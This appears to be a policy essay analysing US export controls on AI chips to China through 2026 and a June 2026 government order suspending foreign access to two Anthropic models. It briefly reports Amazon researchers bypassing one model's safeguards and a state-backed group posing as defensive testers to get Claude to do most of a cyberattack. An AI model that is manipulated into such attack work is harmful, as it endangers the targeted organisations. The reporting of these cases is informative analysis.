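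Nvidia responded by slowing the connections but not the processor. Its H800, made for China, scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but was legal because its connections ran at 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test. Exporters now needed a licence for any chip with a score of at least 4,800, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop companies from combining many small chips to get the same power. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" for somewhat weaker chips, which exporters had to report in advance, and counts 43 countries under the wider licence requirement. BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to limit China's ability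 to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

The next rule, on December 2, 2024, targeted the parts and machines China needs to make its own AI chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. The memory limit, a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, covered every kind of high-bandwidth memory then in production. BIS also claimed authority over more equipment made outside the United States. It said it aimed to slow Chinese production of advanced chips for weapons and AI.

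In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. The rule would have capped most countries at about 790 million points of total processing performance (TPP), the official name for the processing score, through 2027. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 points, so the cap was roughly 50,000 H100s per country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The administration issued it partly because Chinese companies had started renting chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

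These four rounds support the argument, but less strongly than their timing suggests. The 2023 rule mostly closed a loophole in the 2022 rule, which Washington would have needed to do even if its view of the stakes hadn't changed. The memory rule and the AI Diffusion Rule are stronger evidence because they extended the controls to new inputs and countries. The 2022 rule supports the argument in a different way, since officials acted on a forecast before most people had used a capable AI model.

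### The reversals of 2025

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the decision followed protests from industry and American partners. The administration promised a replacement but didn't issue one for 18 months. In the meantime, data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers.

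Policy on the H20 changed faster. Nvidia had designed this chip to comply with the 2023 rule, and its score of 2,368 was just under the gray zone's threshold of 2,400. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps a great deal in running trained models. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for it, citing the risk that China would use it in supercomputers. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

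In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The administration reasoned that Nvidia already had better chips. According to congressional figures reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Beijing has let in only a fraction of them.

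| Period | Best Nvidia chip China could legally buy | Score | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until autumn 2022 | A100 | 4,992 | None |
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | About 15,800 | Slower connections |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | Score below the limits |
| April to July 2025 | Weaker chips than the H20 | Below 2,368 | Licence needed for the H20 |
| July to December 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | Licence, later 15% of revenue |
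| Since December 2025 | H200 | About 15,800 | Licence, 25% of proceeds |

The H200 has 6.7 times the processing power of the H20. The H20 had 15% of the H100's processing power, while the H200 has a little under half that of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at the same precision, so the US loosened its controls on chip sales even relative to the frontier. The licensing figures run to May 2026, a month after Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview. These approvals would be very hard to explain if officials' view of the stakes had been the only thing driving policy.

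### The rule of November 16, 2026

The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule mainly covers the renting of chips. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million points of "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries. At about 15,800 points per H100, that is about 760 chips, and Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) gives roughly 750. Either figure is under 1% of the 100,000 or so chips used in the largest American training runs of 2025.

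Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, which would be useful for serving customers but not for training one large model. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS will presume a supplier knew who a data centre's customers were if the data centre won't provide enough information about them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already in place can also need a licence if an operator starts using them for Chinese customers above the limit.

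Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, is exempt if the data centre files certain information. This exemption may be difficult to police because Alibaba and ByteDance both run such systems and build advanced AI models.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion to China likely. American companies operating there don't need a licence, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they must report monthly. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into a Malaysian data centre without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The US government may trust American operators more, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage. A&O Shearman's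 *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that the Commerce secretary can add more countries to the list.

Early reports disagreed about when the rule took effect. The Associated Press story in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) said it did so immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said it would take 90 days. Legal analyses of the text, including Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), give the date as November 19, when the government formally published the rule. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

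By the end of November, BIS hadn't explained how it would judge applications. It is taking comments until mid-January, so the rule could still change. Meanwhile, Nvidia paused some orders from operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

The rule loosened controls by formally ending the AI Diffusion Rule, including its restriction on model weights. It also kept favourable treatment for the United Arab Emirates, for which BIS normally presumes that it will approve a licence. The UAE obtained that status in July 2026, when AI was more capable than ever, so AI's growing capability doesn't explain why Washington trusts some buyers more than others.

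### Megaspeed and the timing of the new rule

The overall tightening of the controls since September 2022 is weak evidence that AI progress drove it, because almost any policy that ended up stricter over those four years would also correlate with AI's large gains in capability. The dates of individual decisions are more informative, and most decisions since May 2025 have more immediate explanations than AI progress.

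The November rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided Chinese customers with computing power from Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. According to ETV Bharat's chronology, the Commerce Department started investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had sent chips to China illegally. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, American agents and Singapore's police inspected it, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. The Commerce Department didn't put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until late November 2026, 17 months later.

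The Megaspeed case had become a public embarrassment by the time BIS released the rule on November 16. Four days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of contact with Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies spying, and Megaspeed says it follows the rules. Trump later said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia board reinstates Huang as president and CEO as probe continues*. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been late to act on Megaspeed.

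*US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule curbing China's remote access to AI chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that BIS didn't write. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese academic Chen Hong attributes the rule to domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in that interpretation, but Chen is probably right about the timing.

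The scandal explains the policy's content less well. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to restrict remote access, and the AI Diffusion Rule was an attempt to address the same problem almost two years earlier. The policy was ready, and the scandal removed the political obstacle to it.

### Bargaining, money and doubts about the controls

Bargaining with China explains much of the earlier delay. Washington avoided new controls in 2025 partly to keep rare earths flowing. Trump came close to admitting that this continued when he suggested that Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. But bargaining doesn't easily explain why the rule appeared on the day Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping, unless Trump wanted a concession to trade. If Washington softens the rule before the truce expires in January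 2027, that motive would become the best explanation.

Government revenue explains very little of the US decision to allow the sales. A 25% share of the $2.4 billion in H200s and related chips that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers in its latest quarter is $600 million. Four such quarters would bring in less than 0.05% of annual federal revenue. The share may still have helped politically, because it let Trump present the sales as a deal for taxpayers.

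The companies' own revenue is a much stronger motive, and they acted on it by lobbying. Industry opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, Huang spent months arguing for H200 sales, and both got what they wanted. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* describes Huang as the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls. The government issued its toughest rule in almost two years during his 11-day absence, which suggests that he had influence, though this is a crude test. He returned on November 23 with Trump's help, as Associated Press' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO amid ongoing investigations* (2026) reports. A week later, the rule was still in force and members of Congress were still investigating, but that is too soon to tell whether he can weaken the rule.

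Some officials also sincerely doubted that the controls worked, and shared Huang's view that a ban would mainly help Huawei. That view was reasonable in mid-2025, but it became weaker once Beijing refused to let in most of the H200s that Washington had approved. If these doubts had been the main reason for the reversals, Washington should have restricted direct sales again when the evidence changed. Instead it restricted renting and left the H200 policy in place. A Chinese company can now apply to own thousands of H200s at home, while a Malaysian data centre owner needs a licence to keep renting 800 to that company. The best defence of this arrangement is that the chips for rent abroad include Blackwells, which Chinese companies can't buy.

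Concern about AI's strategic importance probably explains why neither administration abandoned the controls and why many members of Congress from both parties want more. It doesn't explain why Washington approved H200 sales to China in December 2025 or waited until November 2026 to restrict renting chips. The incentive to restrict access persisted, but for about 18 months other incentives were often stronger.

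### Why other suppliers keep selling

A government that wants to withhold an input often needs other countries to withhold it too. Suppose three countries make interchangeable chipmaking tools, and selling them to China would earn the sellers a total profit of $12 billion. If any of them sells, each of the three suffers $5 billion of damage to its security. The table shows what one country gains or loses, in billions of dollars.

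| What the other two do | This country sells | This country refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 12 − 5 = 7 | 0 |
| One sells | 6 − 5 = 1 | −5 |
| Both sell | 4 − 5 = −1 | −5 |

Selling is better in every row, so all three sell and each loses $1 billion, although none would have lost anything if all had refused. The incentive to sell is strongest when the other two refuse, because the only seller gets the whole market.

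Rising stakes can solve this problem. If the damage to each country grows from $5 billion to $13 billion, a country that sells alone loses $1 billion instead of gaining $7 billion, so it prefers to refuse as long as the others do. Each country still has to trust the others to refuse, since its own refusal achieves nothing once another country is selling. But the damage is rarely the same for every member. If it rises to $13 billion for the United States and stays at $5 billion for the Netherlands, the Dutch still gain $7 billion by selling alone. The United States could then pay them $8 billion to refuse, which would leave both countries better off, or threaten a penalty larger than $7 billion.

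Washington's October 2022 rules stopped American toolmakers from making sales to China that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still make. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in early 2023 to adopt similar limits, which took effect in July and September of that year. ASML got about 14% of its revenue from China in 2022 and more than a quarter in 2023, partly because Chinese buyers stocked up before the Dutch limits arrived. BIS then widened its own list in October 2023, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq. In December 2024, Washington rewarded both countries by exempting them from its new rule's broadest claim over foreign-made equipment, but it didn't exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

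The alliance remains incomplete because the Netherlands and Japan do not match US limits on chipmaking tools. American senators are considering a bill to compel them to do so. The Western allies in CoCom had similar disputes during the Cold War.

Alekseev and Lin simulate a conflict between the United States and China to estimate how much allied cooperation strengthens export policy. China's export policy has a larger effect than America's when each country acts alone, but America's becomes much more powerful than China's when all the Western allies coordinate with Washington. Reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. The simulation covers military goods in general. For AI chips, allied cooperation should matter less at the design stage, which American companies already dominate, and reshipping should matter more, because a server worth hundreds of thousands of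 dollars fits on a pallet.

The countries that host data centres are a harder problem than the Netherlands or Japan. Malaysia has attracted 385.7 billion ringgit (£71.5 billion) of data-centre-related investment since 2021, according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*, and Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026. Malaysia is friendly with Beijing and has no obvious reason to fear a stronger Chinese AI industry. In the example, the damage to Malaysia would be close to zero, so it would want to sell however decisive AI became in the contest between Washington and Beijing.

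The remaining option is to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may respond to them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. Such threats can work while a country has no other source of comparable chips. Malaysia's government said it wouldn't let anyone use the country to get around export controls, and Singapore opened talks with Washington about how the rule would apply.

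### Smuggled and rented chips

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made the most widely quoted estimate of how much computing power China gets through other countries. In October 2026 it estimated that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling another 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that, before the new rule, the institute projected that rented compute would make up a quarter of the total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

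King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, suggested in May that renting could already be adding more than 60% to China's compute. That percentage is relative to the compute China has from other sources, whereas the 24% estimate is a share of its total. An addition of 60% would make rented chips about 38% of the total, so the two estimates still disagree, but by much less than 60% and 24% suggest.

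Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. Its low estimate is 290,000, while its high estimate would mean that most of China's AI compute at the time was smuggled. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Mismatched trade records can also have innocent causes, such as differences in how countries record goods in transit.

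American prosecutors say one company bought at least $510 million of Nvidia servers and sent them to China. When an export-control officer visited a warehouse in December 2025, staff allegedly showed him dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. In another case, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is in, but opposes a bill that would require location checks.

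In 2025 the United States had only eight export-control officers abroad to check for leaks, and only one of them was in South-East Asia. It plans to have 20 worldwide by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later if Congress pays for them.

The new rule may also lead some operators to smuggle chips they now rent out. Some smaller operators have only Chinese customers, and people in the industry told reporters, in an article carried by Mint, that these firms might make more money by disappearing and shipping their chips to China. If a quarter of the chips now rented to Chinese companies were smuggled into China, the country would lose 18% of its compute instead of 24%. Larger operators are more likely to look for American customers. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027.

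### What the controls have done to China's compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total AI compute in two ways and gets similar results. Adding up domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud rental gives the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, or an eighth of the world's total. Estimating how much computing Chinese companies need for their work gives 2.8 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

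Without the controls, China would probably have much more compute. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and other newly restricted countries had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. The world's compute is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so if China alone had kept a 20–25% share, it would have the equivalent of 4 million to 5 million H100s instead of 2.7 million. On this rough calculation, the controls have reduced China's compute by a third to a half. The true effect may be smaller, because the 20–25% included some sales to other countries, and because American companies increased their spending so fast after 2023 that China's share might have fallen anyway.

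Supporters of the controls point to how far Huawei trails Nvidia. David Feith writes in a Hudson Institute paper that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. If that is right, the December 2024 memory rule may matter more than the better-known limits on chips.

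Supporters also have evidence that the new rule is having an effect. The day after it came into force, the Malaysian arm of the data-centre operator Damac, which provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier. Mint adds that American companies could take over the capacity Chinese tenants leave behind, though this would change the balance only slightly. For example, if the United States had 75% of the world's compute and China had 12.5%, the ratio would be 6 to 1. A 24% cut in China's share would raise the ratio to 7.9 to 1 if the chips sat idle, or 8.2 to 1 if American companies rented them all.

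Critics reply that limiting China's compute was never an end in itself. The best Chinese models are only about six months behind the American ones, even though China has a small fraction of America's computing power. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, agrees that compute is scarce in China and reports that Chinese firms have responded with their own innovations. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines, partly because they lack compute and capital. If those areas turn out to be what matters, the controls will have steered China towards them.

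But the six-month gap is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because close to half of China's compute has been coming through the leaks. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. The claim needs confirmation, but if it is true, those models are very little evidence of what Chinese developers could do without American chips.

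DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, while most other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for training. If V5 stayed within six months of the best American models, that would be the strongest evidence yet that denying China foreign chips doesn't keep it far behind. A long delay, or a return to rented Nvidia chips, would suggest that it does.

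## The June 2026 order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models

American chip controls have mostly targeted China, even when they applied to data centres in Malaysia. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users everywhere, including those in allied countries, from two AI models that were already deployed. The order lasted 18 days. It supports the argument about strategic decisiveness only if officials were trying to preserve an American lead, since fear of misuse would have been a reason to act even without a rival.

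### The order and the shutdown

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before their release. According to Compliance Week, he directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days of early access. He also ordered a classified test of cyber capability and let the NSA's director decide which models qualify. The executive order gave no agency the power to license or block a release.

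A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards and went only to selected users. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards while stress-testing it.

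The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had only 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter, though they may not have seen everything the government had.

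Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on June 12. It required "an individually-validated license" before any export of the two models, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying (News Times 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers using the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, and some businesses had to stop mid-task.

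### How access came back

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable remained until June 30, when Lutnick lifted them for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

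Some foreign organisations did not regain access to Mythos when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for more American and international partners. A government can therefore keep restricting a model informally if the developer wants to avoid another order.

Other developers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on June 26 a second developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. That developer called this a short-term step. Tech Policy Press calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime", which seems fair for those weeks. Trump's review scheme was still voluntary, but developers had just seen that declining to cooperate could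 lead to restrictions like those on Anthropic's models.

By September, relations had improved. Lutnick told an interviewer that he trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### Treating remote use as an export

Export controls normally apply when goods, software or technical information pass to a foreigner. For AI, they had covered chips and, briefly, the weights of the most powerful closed models. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights, so Commerce had to treat the use of a model as itself an export.

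Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

| Object of control | Foreigners affected | Fit with earlier export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly Anthropic's own foreign staff | Good, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs, such as code for an attack | Users who ask for them | Arguable, since the law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items |
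| Any use of the model | All users | Poor, since using software remotely hasn't usually counted as an export |

Lutnick's order covered any use of the models. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS) said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

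Commerce relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS can impose this requirement by sending a letter to a single company, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment.

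The second provision doesn't fit a worldwide ban well. Harvard Law Review finds it odd that Commerce used a rule about a defined set of countries to restrict every foreign national, and notes that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In Commerce's defence, a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as a German customer, and neither Anthropic nor BIS could be sure of detecting the deception. But an American accomplice could have opened an account just as easily, and the order didn't restrict Americans. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority.

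The November 2026 chip rule seems to be a legally safer way to achieve a similar goal. It requires licences for the chips in the data centre, so BIS doesn't have to claim that renting is an export. It also loosened Washington's published rules on models by ending the Biden-era restriction on weights, even though Commerce has shown that it can shut down a model with a letter.

### Misuse, rivalry or a political quarrel

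The two main motives for blocking foreign access, preventing misuse and denying help to a rival, would lead a government to respond differently to better safeguards. Suppose that each year foreign sales of a model earn $2 billion, misuse by foreign users does $5 billion of expected damage, and the help the model gives a rival costs the United States another $3 billion. Either motive alone would justify blocking foreign access. If better safeguards then cut the damage from misuse by 90%, to $0.5 billion, a government that cares only about misuse should reopen access, because the sales are worth more than the remaining damage. A government that also counts the rival's gain should keep the ban, because the total cost is still $3.5 billion.

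Washington reopened access after Anthropic added safeguards against cyber misuse, MeriTalk reports. An 18-day ban could do little to protect a lead of six or seven months, and none of Anthropic's three commitments, as DW describes them, mentions distillation, the most obvious way for a rival to use Fable to catch up. The first organisations to get Mythos back were defending infrastructure. If Sacks's account is right, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it altogether. Withdrawal would have taken the best available model away from American companies too, which a government trying to stay ahead would have little reason to do.

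Some observers still read the order as part of the contest with China. *Dependence Day*, a paper from France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (council on AI and digital policy), describes the order as an extension of the chip controls, meant to prevent a repeat of DeepSeek's surprise success in January 2025. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to Chinese and Russian military intelligence, and after lifting the ban he wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company, which already barred users in China.

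Tech Policy Press suggests that officials suspected people in China could use American models to attack American infrastructure. The officials had reason to worry, given a campaign that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had told Claude it was doing defensive testing. The group then used Claude for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in an attack on about 30 organisations, and broke into a few of them. This danger comes from a rival, but it doesn't depend on who leads in AI, because a country with no AI industry could do the same damage with a rented American model.

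The main weakness of the misuse explanation is that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. This weakens the rivalry explanation just as much, since a rival could have used those models too. A political quarrel fits the evidence better. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use AI risk measures as political leverage over companies.

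Fear of misuse best explains why the government acted and why it stopped. The quarrel probably helps explain why it acted so abruptly and against only one company. The evidence that the government wanted to keep a lead is much weaker, so the order gives little support to premise 3, in which the loss from a rival's gain drives the refusal.

The two fears could merge later. If AI-assisted cyber attacks came close to deciding a war, the United States could lose because a rival misused an American model, and better safeguards might not reassure anyone. Officials apparently didn't think Fable was near that point, since they let it go back on sale abroad within three weeks.

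### Responses in allied countries

Allied governments had to plan around what Washington could do, whatever its motive. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said much the same. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to Fortune (2026).

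In an April article, Chatham House advised middle powers to be careful about entrusting their security to AI systems they don't control. It also recommended that the United States and its partners work together to restrict adversaries' access to advanced models, by controlling who can query them, for what and on what scale. In June, the United States restricted access on its own, and its allies were among those shut out.

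National AI programmes won't remove this dependence soon. Britain increased its public AI computing capacity about tenfold in the year after January 2025, but its largest public AI system, Isambard-AI, draws only about 5 megawatts of power. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single cluster for training a leading model needs 25 to 35 times as much. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000, and the EU will still have to import its chips. CNAS found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. Most of the large national programmes predate the order, so they are poor evidence of a reaction to it.

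Running a model is much cheaper than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build enough computing capacity to run models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The country would still need a good model that nobody could take away, and for now the best candidates are Chinese.

### Chinese open-weight models and their limits

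Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected the order to make much of the world prefer Chinese open-weight models to leading American ones, "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, thinks the ban drew attention to the main attraction of open models, which is that no country can suddenly forbid their use. These forecasts and opinions don't establish how many customers switched, and an 18-day ban may be too short to make a company rebuild its software.

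Foreign customers who switched would lose capability in cyber defence. In British and American tests on 41 recent browser flaws, Moonshot's Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. But the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards. Foreign customers of Fable get the version with safeguards, so the gap may be smaller for some security work than it was in the tests.

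AEI, an American think tank, claims that a Chinese model released in June might already match Mythos on cyber security. If so, refusing to supply Mythos would achieve almost nothing. The July tests make such a match unlikely for open models, since the best before Kimi K3 scored only 24% on the same set of browser flaws and Kimi K3 scored 32%.

Open models can also become harder to get. During the summer, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly defended open models, saying that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the Chinese models, were arguing the opposite to officials that week.

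China might also restrict access to its own models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing could do this with later generations, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. This also follows from the argument about decisiveness, because a country that catches up has more to lose by giving its best models away. There is little evidence of such restrictions so far. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, a month after the American order, and planned to release its weights that same month.

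Beijing couldn't recall copies already downloaded, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights domestically and keep enough computing power to run them. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on systems with at least 64 AI chips. A country that relies on a foreign cloud company to run the model can still lose access.

### Whether a promise of access could be credible

Stored models fall behind within months, so Woodward and Rogoyski also want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of continued access to the best ones, similar to the assurances governments seek for energy and defence supplies. The supplying government would publish its criteria for restricting models, consult allies before restricting one, exempt certain users and offer remedies if it broke the agreement. A buyer could also ask for a contract with the developer that provides notice and time to switch. However,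 such a contract with Anthropic would have been of little use in June, because the government had ordered the shutdown.

The agreement that ended the ban had few of these features. Spencer Fane, an American law firm, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing back the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers had no part in the talks, and the agreement gave them no protection.

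A written promise is credible only if breaking it would cost the supplier more than keeping it. Suppose that in some future emergency, cutting off allied users would spare the United States $10 billion in expected damage but lose it $2 billion in sales. The United States would then break an unenforced promise. If there were also a 60% chance that an ally would retaliate by withholding something valuable, as the Netherlands could with ASML's machines, and retaliation would cost the United States $15 billion, the expected cost of breaking the promise would rise to $11 billion ($2 billion in sales plus $9 billion from retaliation), and the United States would keep it. But if AI became so dangerous that the cut-off would save $30 billion, the United States would break even this promise. Such a guarantee is therefore least reliable when the stakes are highest, which is when the ally would need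 it most.

Congress could make an arbitrary cut-off harder. Rozenshtein wants it to set meaningful standards and a defined process for restricting models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar days before the order, including protection against political favouritism. A law would bind the Commerce Department better than a letter does, but Congress can change its own laws. In 1946 it cut Britain off from atomic research without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. An ally would be safer with a public agreement that Congress had approved.

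The ally could also insist on holding a copy of the model. If an American developer licensed a model to run in a British government data centre, the US government couldn't switch it off overnight. But the developer would have to trust British security, and a US government worried about theft would probably allow this for an older model long before the newest one.

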